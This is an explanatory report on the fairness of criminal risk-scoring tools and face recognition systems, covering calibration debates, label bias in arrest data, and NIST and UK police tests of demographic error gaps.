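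Investigators can check whether the records are accurate and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman gives the example of a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because abused prisoners reoffend more often. Even if the prediction is accurate, the board is making the prisoner suffer again for a wrong done to him.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a tool by its effect on a minority group as a whole, including potential victims of crime. Hellman replies that benefits to other people cannot make up for unfairness to the people the tool scores. If an exam wrongly gave well-prepared men low grades, less-prepared men who never took it might face weaker competition for jobs, but the exam would still be unfair to the men who took it.

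Hellman's measure gives little indication of what is wrong. On PATTERN's general score, the ratio is about 1.8 for Black men and 1.6 for Native American men (against 0.5 for white men), although the score errs in opposite directions for Black and Native American men. A calibration check reveals this difference, but it relies on the arrest records being correct, and errors in those records are among the things she wants people to look for.

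### Does calibration survive?

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) tests eleven proposed measures against a case in which nothing unfair seems to happen. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict more accurately.

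Suppose the coins land heads in exactly the proportions marked on them. Room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. In each room, ten coins land heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
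| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm fails ten of the eleven measures, including Hellman's ratio, and passes only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. The example also shows that equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the measures at once but do not guarantee it. Here the results differ between the rooms because room A has clearer cases.

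Hedden's claim concerns only predictions, and he accepts that a court can use a fair prediction unfairly. He says that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that failing one of the other measures may still be evidence of a problem. He also notes that the rooms in his example, unlike race, have no history of oppression and no influence on how the coins land.

Critics think the difference between coins and people matters more than Hedden allows. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. On that view, a measure that is irrelevant to coins may still matter for defendants. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, disputes calibration, the one measure Hedden keeps. He argues that people do not consider a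 lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

A court can also easily discriminate while using calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a court that wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% reoffend. The court uses arrest histories to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores those histories for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. It detains anyone who scores above 30%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are detained. To detect this, an auditor would need to know what information the court had ignored.

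### When arrests stand in for crimes

Label bias in arrest records can make a calibration check give the wrong result. If we assume for simplicity that police never arrest an innocent person, the share of people with a given score who are arrested equals the share who reoffend multiplied by the chance that police arrest a reoffender.

If 20% of people with a given risk score are arrested in each group, the score is calibrated to arrest. But if police catch 50% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, the true rates of reoffending at that score are 40% in the first group and 50% in the second. The score is unfair to the first group by the standard of calibration itself, because its members are less likely to reoffend than people in the second group with the same score. No check against arrest records would reveal this.

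Label bias can also affect the base rates that the impossibility results depend on. If 60% of both groups reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the records would show Broward's base rates of 51% and 39%. The fairness measures would then conflict when applied to arrests, but would not have to conflict when applied to actual reoffending. These catch rates are invented, but the arrest records alone cannot rule them out. Chouldechova raises the same worry about her own results, citing FBI figures that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

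Many researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion than with drug or traffic offences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that preference on about 3.5 million violent incidents reported to police in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The researchers compared how often the incidents led to an arrest.

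Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and forcible rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates. Most of that difference arose because police forces in areas with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of over-policing may be less willing to cooperate.

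Label bias can make a tool overstate or understate a group's risk. Minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which would make a tool overstate their offending. A tool trained on arrests for assault might understate Black offenders' risk relative to white offenders'. When Fogliato and colleagues used regression to isolate the effect of race, the direction of the effect depended on which crimes they included. They also warn that arrest data can severely understate reoffending by some groups, such as sex offenders.

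The study leaves out crimes that nobody reported, and its 16 states do not include Florida. Fogliato and colleagues say that their data alone cannot correct the bias, so there is no simple way to adjust the Broward figures.

Bao and colleagues (2021) criticised how computer scientists use the COMPAS records to test new fairness methods. According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), their objections include label bias, unreliable records of race, racial bias in the other variables, and no trustworthy record of who really reoffended. *Beyond Incompatibility* still uses the same data, but only for a technical comparison with earlier work. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) repeats advice not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice.

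Mayson (2019) goes further in *Bias In, Bias Out*, arguing that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion and that the state should not use those risks to justify coercion.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that some inequality must remain, but more accurate prediction can reduce it. In the earlier example, a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 forced a gap of 17 percentage points between the false positive rates. If a better tool raised PPV to 0.80 and cut FNR to 0.20 for both groups, the false positive rates would be 21% and 13%, a gap of 8 points. The available information limits how accurate a developer can make the tool.

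The theorems also do not justify poor performance on several measures at once. PATTERN's general score has a higher false positive rate for Black men than for white men (41% against 19%), and its flags are less often correct for Black men (66% against 72%). If its flags were 72% correct for them too, and it still missed 23% of those who reoffend, the false positive rate for Black men would be about 31% by Chouldechova's identity. Roughly 10 points of the 22-point gap therefore come from less reliable flags, which unequal base rates do not require.

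Whether the remaining gap is acceptable is a moral and political question. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about how to resolve the conflict. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems mostly show that flawed definitions conflict with each other. Hellman thinks an unequal error ratio creates a duty to examine where the base rates came from.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens to people who are flagged as high risk. In Chouldechova's calculation, halving the penalty halves the average extra harm to Black people who do not reoffend, without any change to the score. Mayson would go further and have courts respond to high risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible, which would make a false positive much less harmful.

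## Laboratory tests of face recognition software

Tests of face recognition mostly avoid the label bias that makes arrest records hard to interpret. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, so a tester who knows the identities can count the errors directly. The main difficulty is that results from good photographs may not apply to the blurred or badly lit ones that police often search with.

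### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made unequal errors widely known, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not software that identifies people. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one existing benchmark and 86% of another, so a product could do well on both and still fail on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a better balance of gender and skin type.

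"Gender Shades" (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photo. The highest error rate among the three products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These figures cannot be used to estimate how often a police search returns the wrong person, because software that guesses gender does not compare one face with another.

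The three companies soon revised their products. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of those women. Public criticism seems to have led the companies it named to reduce their errors, at least on the portraits from the first audit.

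### The Congress test

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to search police mugshots for members of Congress. The software matched 28 of the 535 members to other people, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 5%. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

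Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which was meant for tasks such as finding celebrities on social media. In its documentation, it recommended 99% for law enforcement. Amazon also suggested that the mugshots might include a disproportionate number of people of colour, which would give members of colour more chances of a false match. The ACLU answered that software with an inaccurate default setting and little guidance was dangerous in itself.

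A higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches, as Amazon said, but a police force that kept the default setting would have used the same threshold as the ACLU.

### NIST's 2019 study

In a much larger test, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It published the results in *Demographic Effects* in December 2019. The images were mugshots and photographs of visa applicants, applicants for immigration benefits, and travellers entering the United States. *Demographic Effects* was the first study of demographic effects in searches of a database.

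False matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent in some groups as in others. The rates were higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by one of the study's authors. The size of the gap varied widely between algorithms.

The consequences of an error depend on the kind of search. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again, but a false match in a database search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for investigation.

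A few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. This is possible because a search algorithm, unlike a one-to-one comparison, can use information from the rest of the database. Many algorithms just compare the probe image with each stored face, so false positives increase with the size of the database. Others adjust each score according to the other stored faces, and some of these keep the false positive rate fairly stable as the database grows.

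### How far the gap has closed

Overall accuracy has improved, with the lowest error rate in NIST's mugshot searches falling by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. In a database of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm missed about one correct match in 2,000 at a setting where 0.3% of searches for people not in the database returned a false match.

The ratios between groups have not shrunk so reliably. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its current results page, covers one-to-one comparisons. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about one in 33,000 comparisons between different people is a false match, then calculates the rate for each region of birth, age group and sex. Region of birth is a rough substitute for ethnicity, which the records do not include. The Federation of American Scientists summarised the results from March 2025:

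| Groups compared | Algorithms | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| West African and Eastern European people | Average of the top ten | 23 |
| Women and men | Average of the top ten | 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | Average of the top ten | 2.9 |
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | The top algorithm | 358 |

Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups. The federation compared successive versions of leading algorithms and found that some developers had significantly reduced the gap in false matches, while the gap had widened in other products.

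NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a separate test that uses visa-style portraits to search a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false candidate. In its examples, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches, and the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

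Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the makeup of the database, as Amazon had suspected in the Congress test. The database contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has more potential lookalikes. NIST suggests dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the database. This approximate correction reduces the gap for East Asian women to about 60-fold, but increases the gap for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold, because the database contains only 10,675 of them.

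The most extreme ratios are the least certain. There are fewer images of narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds more noise. Also, if clerks in some countries more often attach the wrong name to a visa photograph, the test will count some correct matches as false. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5-fold. That figure comes from a private conversation, without published data that others could check.

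### What the ratio hides

The ratio between two groups' error rates doesn't show how often either group experiences an error. If an algorithm's error rates fall from 4% and 2% to 2% and 1%, the ratio is still two to one, but the gap has halved from two percentage points to one. If the rates were two in a billion and one in a billion, the ratio would be the same, but hardly anyone would be affected.

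Face recognition software can produce far more false matches for some groups than for others. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. A false match lets an impostor pass a one-to-one identity check, or makes a bystander a suspect when the software searches a watchlist.

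Small false match rates also add up over a long watchlist. In the earlier example of 10,000 faces, a one-in-a-million chance of a false match gave an FPIR of about 1%. If the chance were 23 times as high within one group, and everyone on the watchlist belonged to that group, the FPIR for a member of the group who was not on the watchlist would be about 21%. This calculation does not apply to algorithms that adjust their scores to the database.

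### Why some groups get more errors

NIST attributes missed matches largely to photography. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose pale skin, and one at a fixed height will photograph very tall or short people at an angle. These problems make two pictures of the same person look less alike. According to NIST, false matches occur even with excellent portraits, when an algorithm gives unusually high similarity scores to strangers from the same group.

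There is fairly strong evidence that the way a photo is taken affects accuracy. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes tests of 158 systems at the Maryland Test Facility, an American laboratory. Accuracy was lower for people whose skin reflected less light, though the effect varied between systems. When Krishnapriya and colleagues (2019) improved image quality, the accuracy gap between African-American and white people narrowed, mainly because fewer pairs of images of the same person got very low similarity scores. Wu and colleagues (2023) found that images that were too dark or too bright produced more false matches.

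Skin tone itself is a less certain cause. Many studies find higher accuracy for lighter-skinned people, but Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found no conclusive link between darker skin and higher error rates. Most researchers also estimate skin tone from photographs, where lighting affects how dark or light skin looks.

Training data probably explains some of the gap in false matches. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a system trained on images of only one Black person, which would learn to associate dark skin with that individual and not to tell Black people apart. In 2011 researchers found that Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms on East Asian faces. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms now have low false match rates for Chinese people.

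But balancing the training data has not eliminated the gaps between groups. According to Kotwal and Marcel, Wang and colleagues (2019) still found racial gaps after using equal numbers from each group, and Albiero and colleagues (2020) found that balancing men and women did not reduce the gender gap. Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) reduced racial gaps more by including extra African faces than by using equal numbers. Images of different groups can also differ in other ways even when their numbers are equal. In one dataset balanced across four groups, the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the image.

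The effect of facial similarity within a group on false positives is hard to separate from the effect of training. NIST attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. But some algorithms distinguish faces that others confuse, so similarity must depend partly on the features the software learned in training.

Hair and make-up complicate the comparison between men and women. Kurz and colleagues (2025) found that the gender gap disappeared when they compared men and women with matching attributes, but Pangelinan and colleagues (2024) still found more false matches among women after controlling for other factors. Dooley and colleagues (2023) found that the design of the neural network also affects the gap, so developers can change the design as well as the training images.

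### General-purpose models

Some chatbots and other general-purpose AI models can also compare faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine small open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two images showed the same person. Eight were general-purpose models, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on faces. The researchers dropped one of the eight from the analysis because every score it gave was one of two values.

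The researchers measured accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the missed match rate. Random guessing gives 50%. On images from the IJB-C benchmark, five of the eight remaining models had their highest error rate for white people. On another benchmark, Racial Faces in the Wild, all eight had their highest error rate for African people.

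FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model on both benchmarks, with error rates of 5% on the first and 29% on the second. On the second benchmark, its error rate was 35% for African people and 21% for Asian people. With the same threshold for everyone, its false match rate on that benchmark ranged from about 13% for one ethnic group to about 61% for another. These two rates are calculated from the published gap and ratio between them.

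The two benchmarks are too different for the reversal to have a simple explanation. IJB-C gave the models many more images of each person, and the sample included about 5,000 comparisons between white people but only 670 between African people. The study also shows that equal error rates don't make a model useful. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the model with the most equal false match rates was wrong about half the time.

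Öztürk and colleagues tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and used only one wording of the question. Their results therefore do not show how the largest commercial models would perform.

### Are the remaining gaps negligible?

The industry's defenders rely on the algorithms that showed no detectable gap between groups in 2019. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the most accurate search algorithms have "undetectable" differences between groups, and that the best one-to-one algorithms have low error rates for most groups. It adds that an algorithm can have unequal error rates and still be highly accurate. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says that algorithms from suppliers to the FBI and US border authorities are among those with no detectable gap, and that more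 accurate algorithms generally have smaller differences between groups.

Vendors now compete on fairness. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced that its one-to-one algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups and was the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

This is a good argument for choosing the right algorithm, but accurate algorithms can still have large gaps between groups. The top one-to-one algorithm in March 2025 had the 358-fold gap, and some search algorithms still have very large ones. NIST advises buyers to know how their own algorithm behaves and to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

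Critics also say that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. Image quality does affect accuracy. The best algorithm for mugshots missed about one correct match in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs, and one in 500 under better conditions. Surveillance camera images can be far worse than kiosk pictures, and poor images contributed to some of the arrests that followed false matches.

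NIST accepts that its images don't include every kind of defect, but it points out that large gaps in false matches between demographic groups appear even with good portraits. Better cameras alone would therefore not remove these gaps.

Unlike these tests, police investigators have often used no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates even if none looks much like the suspect. Every search for someone who is not in the database then produces false positives, so the FPIR is 100% for all groups. The officer who reviews the list decides whether an innocent person comes under suspicion. NIST's tests do not cover that review or a particular force's settings, although Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested systems as British police configure them.

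Researchers do not yet know whether poor images widen the racial gap in false matches. Grother shows that very low resolution can produce high similarity scores between images of different people. Bhatta and colleagues (2024) found that blur and low resolution increased false matches in database searches, with larger differences between men and women than between racial groups. NIST says that poor quality may widen or narrow the racial gap, depending on the algorithm. Researchers would need a large collection of surveillance-quality images with known identities and demographic details to settle the question, but the Federation of American Scientists says that none exists.

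## Tests of the face recognition systems British police use

All British police forces can search stored photographs for a suspect's face, and 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales also scan the faces of passers-by, according to the news site Policing Insight. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has tested software for both uses. Its tests used the same set of images from 2022, showing 401 volunteers who were actors, extras or teenage police cadets.

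### Searches of the Police National Database

Police search the database with software from the company Cognitec. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers built a smaller database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

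Without a threshold, though, every search for someone who is not in the database also returns candidates. The table shows how often the software made a false match (FPIR) and how often it found the right person (TPIR) at different thresholds.

| | FPIR at 0.7 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
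| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all the false positives among Black volunteers came from searches for women. The false positive rate of 0.04% for white volunteers seems to be based on a single false match, so the exact ratio between the groups is very uncertain, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

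At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, and the inequality was instead in how often it failed to find people. It missed 2% of Asian, 9% of white and 13% of Black volunteers. It missed Black men most often, although it had rarely confused them with anyone else at 0.8.

A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise in the test but may produce many more false positives in police use, because the real database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many. In a later report, the laboratory assumes that a database ten times as large produces about ten times as many false positives, as long as the rate is low. If that holds for Cognitec's software, the overall FPIR of 0.2% would become roughly 20%. Police also search with much worse images than the volunteers' photographs, which can shift the scores.

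### Who is harmed by a false match

A false match harms the person the software wrongly returns, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. That person is in the database because police once detained and photographed them. The match does little to the person in the probe image, whom police still cannot name. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so a search for an unknown Black woman mostly puts other Black women at risk.

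Each group's share of false candidates depends on the images police submit, called probe images, as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory estimated these shares for probe images with the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates, Asian men 27% and white men 29%. Their shares of arrests, calculated from the same report, are about 1%, 7% and 69%. If police instead submitted equal numbers of images from each group, Black women would make up 37% of the top false candidates. The laboratory concludes that the choice of probe images can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

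These figures describe the software's output before anyone checks it. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine every possible match and look for other evidence before acting on it.

### Police chiefs raise the threshold, then lower it

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's report came out. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold. According to the documents, this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited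 benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

British forces ran about 21,000 retrospective searches a month in 2024. At that rate, the higher threshold would have meant nearly 9,000 fewer searches a month with a possible match. But the percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. With the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same were true of real searches, most of the lost matches would have been wrong. But in blurred images the right person may also get a low score, so the higher threshold could have removed many real leads. Counting how many low-scoring candidates turned out to be the right person would show how many correct matches the higher threshold would have removed.

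Pete Fussey, who had reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police position depends heavily on human review, which the laboratory did not test.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the FPIR for Black women was about 10% or higher.

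By November 2025, forces had not told the council of any wrongful arrests from these searches, but journalists have since reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought new software from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the searches on the same volunteers with this software. No wrong candidate scored above 3,051, and no correct match scored below 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the software made no errors for any group.

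Differences reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 97% of Asian, 95% of white and 93% of Black volunteers, and the gap between Asian volunteers and the others was significant.

The new software is clearly better on these photographs, but in real use the safe range may be narrower or may not exist. A database of 19 million contains many more strangers who could score above 3,051, and a poor probe image could lower the correct match's score below 3,981.

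In December 2025 the Home Office said it would test the replacement in operation early in 2026. The old software remained in use in the meantime. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the searches, and expected that work to start by the end of March.

### Two tests of Essex's live cameras

Essex Police has scanned passers-by since August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The force commissioned tests from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory, and the results appeared to conflict.

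In February 2025 the Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. With the threshold at 55, the setting Essex uses, the software identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. According to the force's own summary in Jennings (2026), *Equality impact assessment*, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the camera, the software would identify about ten more Black people than white people.

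The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, when the 401 volunteers walked repeatedly past cameras in London and Cardiff.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Live cameras in Chelmsford | Recorded video from London and Cardiff |
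| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89% |
| TPIR by ethnicity | About 10 points higher for Black than white people, significant | 91% for Black and 88% for white people, not significant |
| People falsely matched | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3 at threshold 55, of whom 2 were Black |

Test conditions may explain much of the gap between the Cambridge researchers' 50.7% and the laboratory's 89%. The laboratory used watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the video, while a real watchlist photograph may be years old. The days were bright and sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. Even so, the TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The Cambridge researchers designed their test to replicate a real deployment, so their figure is probably the better guide to what police can expect. The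 Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises Essex Police, recommended bringing the two teams together to find out why their results differed.

The two studies' findings on ethnicity are closer than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Black men had the highest TPIR in both. In the laboratory's test it was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but a comparison of all six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave a *p*-value of 0.15, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Based on the published standard errors, the gap between Black and white men alone is about three standard errors, which would normally count as significant. That overstates the evidence, because these two groups were chosen as the most extreme after the results were known. More Black volunteers also attended on the day in Piccadilly Circus, when the software did best, which may have raised their TPIR.

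### Six false matches

Black people made up about a quarter of the Cambridge participants but four of the six people falsely matched, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. If every participant had the same chance of a false match, the probability of four or more Black people among the six would be

15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.038,

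or about 4%. The Cambridge report describes the result as "unlikely to be due to chance alone". But it depends on very few people. With three Black people among the six instead of four, the probability would be 17%. The calculation also assumes that everyone walked past equally often, and it tests a pattern that stood out only after the results were in.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report's comment, and the laboratory's results also cast doubt on it. At threshold 55, with 180,000 faces on the watchlist, the software falsely matched two Black volunteers and one Asian volunteer, too few for a useful statistical test. At threshold 50 it falsely matched ten people, with a false positive identification rate of 1.7% for Black volunteers and zero for white volunteers,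 and the variation between groups was statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference at 55 therefore doesn't show that the software treats the groups equally.

False alerts are much rarer with the shorter watchlists that police use. With a watchlist of 1,800 faces, close to Essex's average of about 2,000, the National Physical Laboratory expects one false alert for every 57,000 times someone walks past. The figure for Black women is about one in 12,000, but it is based on a single volunteer.

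The laboratory's definition of "equitable" accepts a significant difference between groups if the consequences are negligible. Its benchmark, taken from police guidance, is fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. At threshold 50, the rate for Black women would be about one in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces and one in 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800. The laboratory therefore calls the software inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one, although the ratio between groups is the same.

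### Is it discrimination to be found more often?

Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this needs further investigation. If so, a Black person would be more likely to be arrested than someone of another race wanted for the same offence. This difference concerns correct matches, while Essex Police says that the central national concern has been false matches. ProPublica objected to a similar inequality in COMPAS, which rated white defendants who went on to reoffend as low risk more often than Black defendants who reoffended.

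Who is worse off also depends on why people are on the watchlist. Essex's lists include missing people and people at risk of serious harm. Being found usually benefits them, so white people in these groups would be worse off if their TPIR were lower. Victims also lose out when the cameras miss offenders.

The Cambridge researchers suggested a lower threshold, which would help the system find more people and might make the rates more equal. It would also produce more false alerts, and could widen the racial gap in those, because they fell almost entirely on Black and Asian people in the laboratory's test.

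Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told Essex Police that lowering the threshold to 51 would raise the TPIR by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points. He thought this was not necessarily worth it, and the force kept its threshold at 55. But the 0.23-point figure appears to come from the test with 180,000 faces. With 2,000 faces, the lower threshold would produce about one extra false alert per 39,000 people walking past, which makes the case against it much weaker.

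### The pause and the return to use

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. An audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, made the pause public in March 2026. The force told Computer Weekly (*Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*) that it had paused because of the potential bias in the Cambridge results. Jennings also links the pause to three false alerts in the nine days before it.

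The campaign group Big Brother Watch had already criticised the force's first equality assessment, which relied on a threshold of 0.6 from the laboratory's test of a different company's software. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so the force could not use that test to determine which threshold was fair for Corsight's software.

Essex Police says on its website that poor-quality images caused all four of the false alerts it had recorded, but the force's equality assessment only partly supports this. One of the August alerts involved a tiny image file, while the assessment describes the image in another as being of reasonable quality. The third involved a side view of a missing child in a large file, and the match scored 75. No false alert in the laboratory's test had scored above 61.

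During the pause, the force raised the minimum size of the faces it uses on the watchlist and in the live video. Corsight said it had reduced the gap in correct identifications. Both studies tested the software before the pause, so they do not show whether the changes worked.

Essex Police resumed using live face recognition in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that 22 deployments had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, none of them false. The force's own list of deployments records one "incorrect intervention". Before the pause, Essex had four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces. At that rate, 353,000 scans would produce about half a false alert on average, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of the changes' effect.

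### London's false alerts

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use software from the Japanese company NEC, and the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested it for them. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), the Metropolitan Police says the software shows no statistically significant difference between groups at some settings. As in Essex, the strength of this evidence depends on how many errors there were to compare.

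London's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were 0.5% of its alerts but 0.0003% of the roughly three million faces scanned. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the error rate among alerts, while a passer-by can use the rate among faces to judge how likely the cameras are to flag them wrongly.

The police benchmark of one false alert per 1,000 faces is very lenient at this scale. London could have had 3,000 false alerts in the year, more than its total number of alerts, and still met the benchmark.

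On a page for the public, Essex Police says that the chance of a false alert is below 0.2%, or less than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The percentage comes from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 faces, and the one in 57,000 from its estimate for a watchlist of 1,800. The force also says on that page that it had scanned more than 108,000 faces before the pause, but it gives the number as 2.6 million in its equality assessment.

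Checking whether London's errors fall equally on different groups requires the ethnicity of the ten people wrongly flagged and of the people who walked past, which neither of London's rates includes. If 15% of the passers-by were Black and error rates were equal, one or two of the ten would probably be Black, and the chance of four or more would be about 5%. A year's errors are therefore enough to reveal a large disparity but too few to measure it precisely.

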